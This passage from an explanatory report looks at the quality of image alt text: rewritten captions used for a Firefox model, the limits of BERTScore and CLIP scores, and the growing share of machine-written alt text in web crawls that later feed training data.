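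Ziadé also checked whether the rewritten captions had kept their meaning and still matched the pictures. He measured meaning with BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's embeddings. The result was 0.899, but without rescaling even unrelated English sentences often score above 0.8. The average CLIP score was 0.274, which he rates as only fair. CLIP scores had almost no correlation with blind readers' ratings in the gazebo study, so a better score would not necessarily mean better alt text. Ziadé does report that people on a test panel generally preferred the rewritten captions.

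The analysis also found 6,210 kinds of object with fewer than 50 examples each. Rewriting a caption can remove an assumption, but it can't supply pictures of rare objects. Web labels cover many more rare objects, which is one reason developers tolerate their other faults.

As of December 2025, Firefox used a model trained on the rewritten captions, and Ziadé wanted to extend the feature to all web images. He writes that nearly half of them lack alt text. HTTP Archive's figures come close to that share only if they count images with an empty alt attribute. If a browser described those images too, its blind users would have to listen to descriptions of borders and background photographs that page authors had marked for screen readers to skip.

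### Machine-written alt text in later crawls

When publishing tools use a model to describe images, they store its text in the alt attribute, where a scraper can collect it as a training label. Some tools automatically send each newly uploaded picture to a commercial model, or fill in missing alt text for a whole library of old pictures at once. A browser that describes an image for its own user doesn't change the page, so it doesn't add the description to what scrapers collect there.

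Use of such tools is growing. Drupal's *AI Image Alt Text project page* listed 12,465 websites using one module for the Drupal publishing system in the week of 15 November 2026, up from 5,524 a year earlier. The count covers only sites that report their software to Drupal, and it doesn't show how many alt texts the module wrote or how many an editor corrected.

No one appears to have measured how much of the web's alt text is machine-written. The closest measurement covers ordinary page text. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran detection software on English-language pages from Common Crawl, the archive from which LAION and DataComp took their alt text. In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third.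 The software flagged only about 1% of .com pages collected in 2021, so false alarms probably account for little of the increase.

These figures don't cover alt text. Pew Research Center, which published the study, says it analysed only the body text of each page and excluded the HTML code, which contains the alt text. It could also date only 10% to 15% of pages, and those are not a random sample. The share for alt text could be higher, because one tool can fill in thousands of fields without anyone reading them, or lower, because so much alt text consists of product titles and file names. Detection software would also have little text to analyse, since many alt texts are only a few words long.

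If machine-written alt text becomes common, developers who scrape the web will train partly on synthetic captions without choosing the captioner or the proportion. Li and colleagues' experiments with known mixtures suggest that a small share would do little harm to recognition, but those mixtures still included the web labels for the same pictures. On a website where a tool writes all the alt text, there may be no human label that names the bird or the village.

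The change could also improve some labels. A plain machine-written description is a better label than "image" or a file name, and pictures that scrapers now skip for lack of text would enter the data. An editor who corrected the draft and added a name would improve the label further. But a developer would have trouble telling the edited text from an unchecked draft, because the alt attribute doesn't record who or what wrote it. Filtering by CLIP score wouldn't separate them either, since a description that gets the direction on a staircase wrong can still score well.
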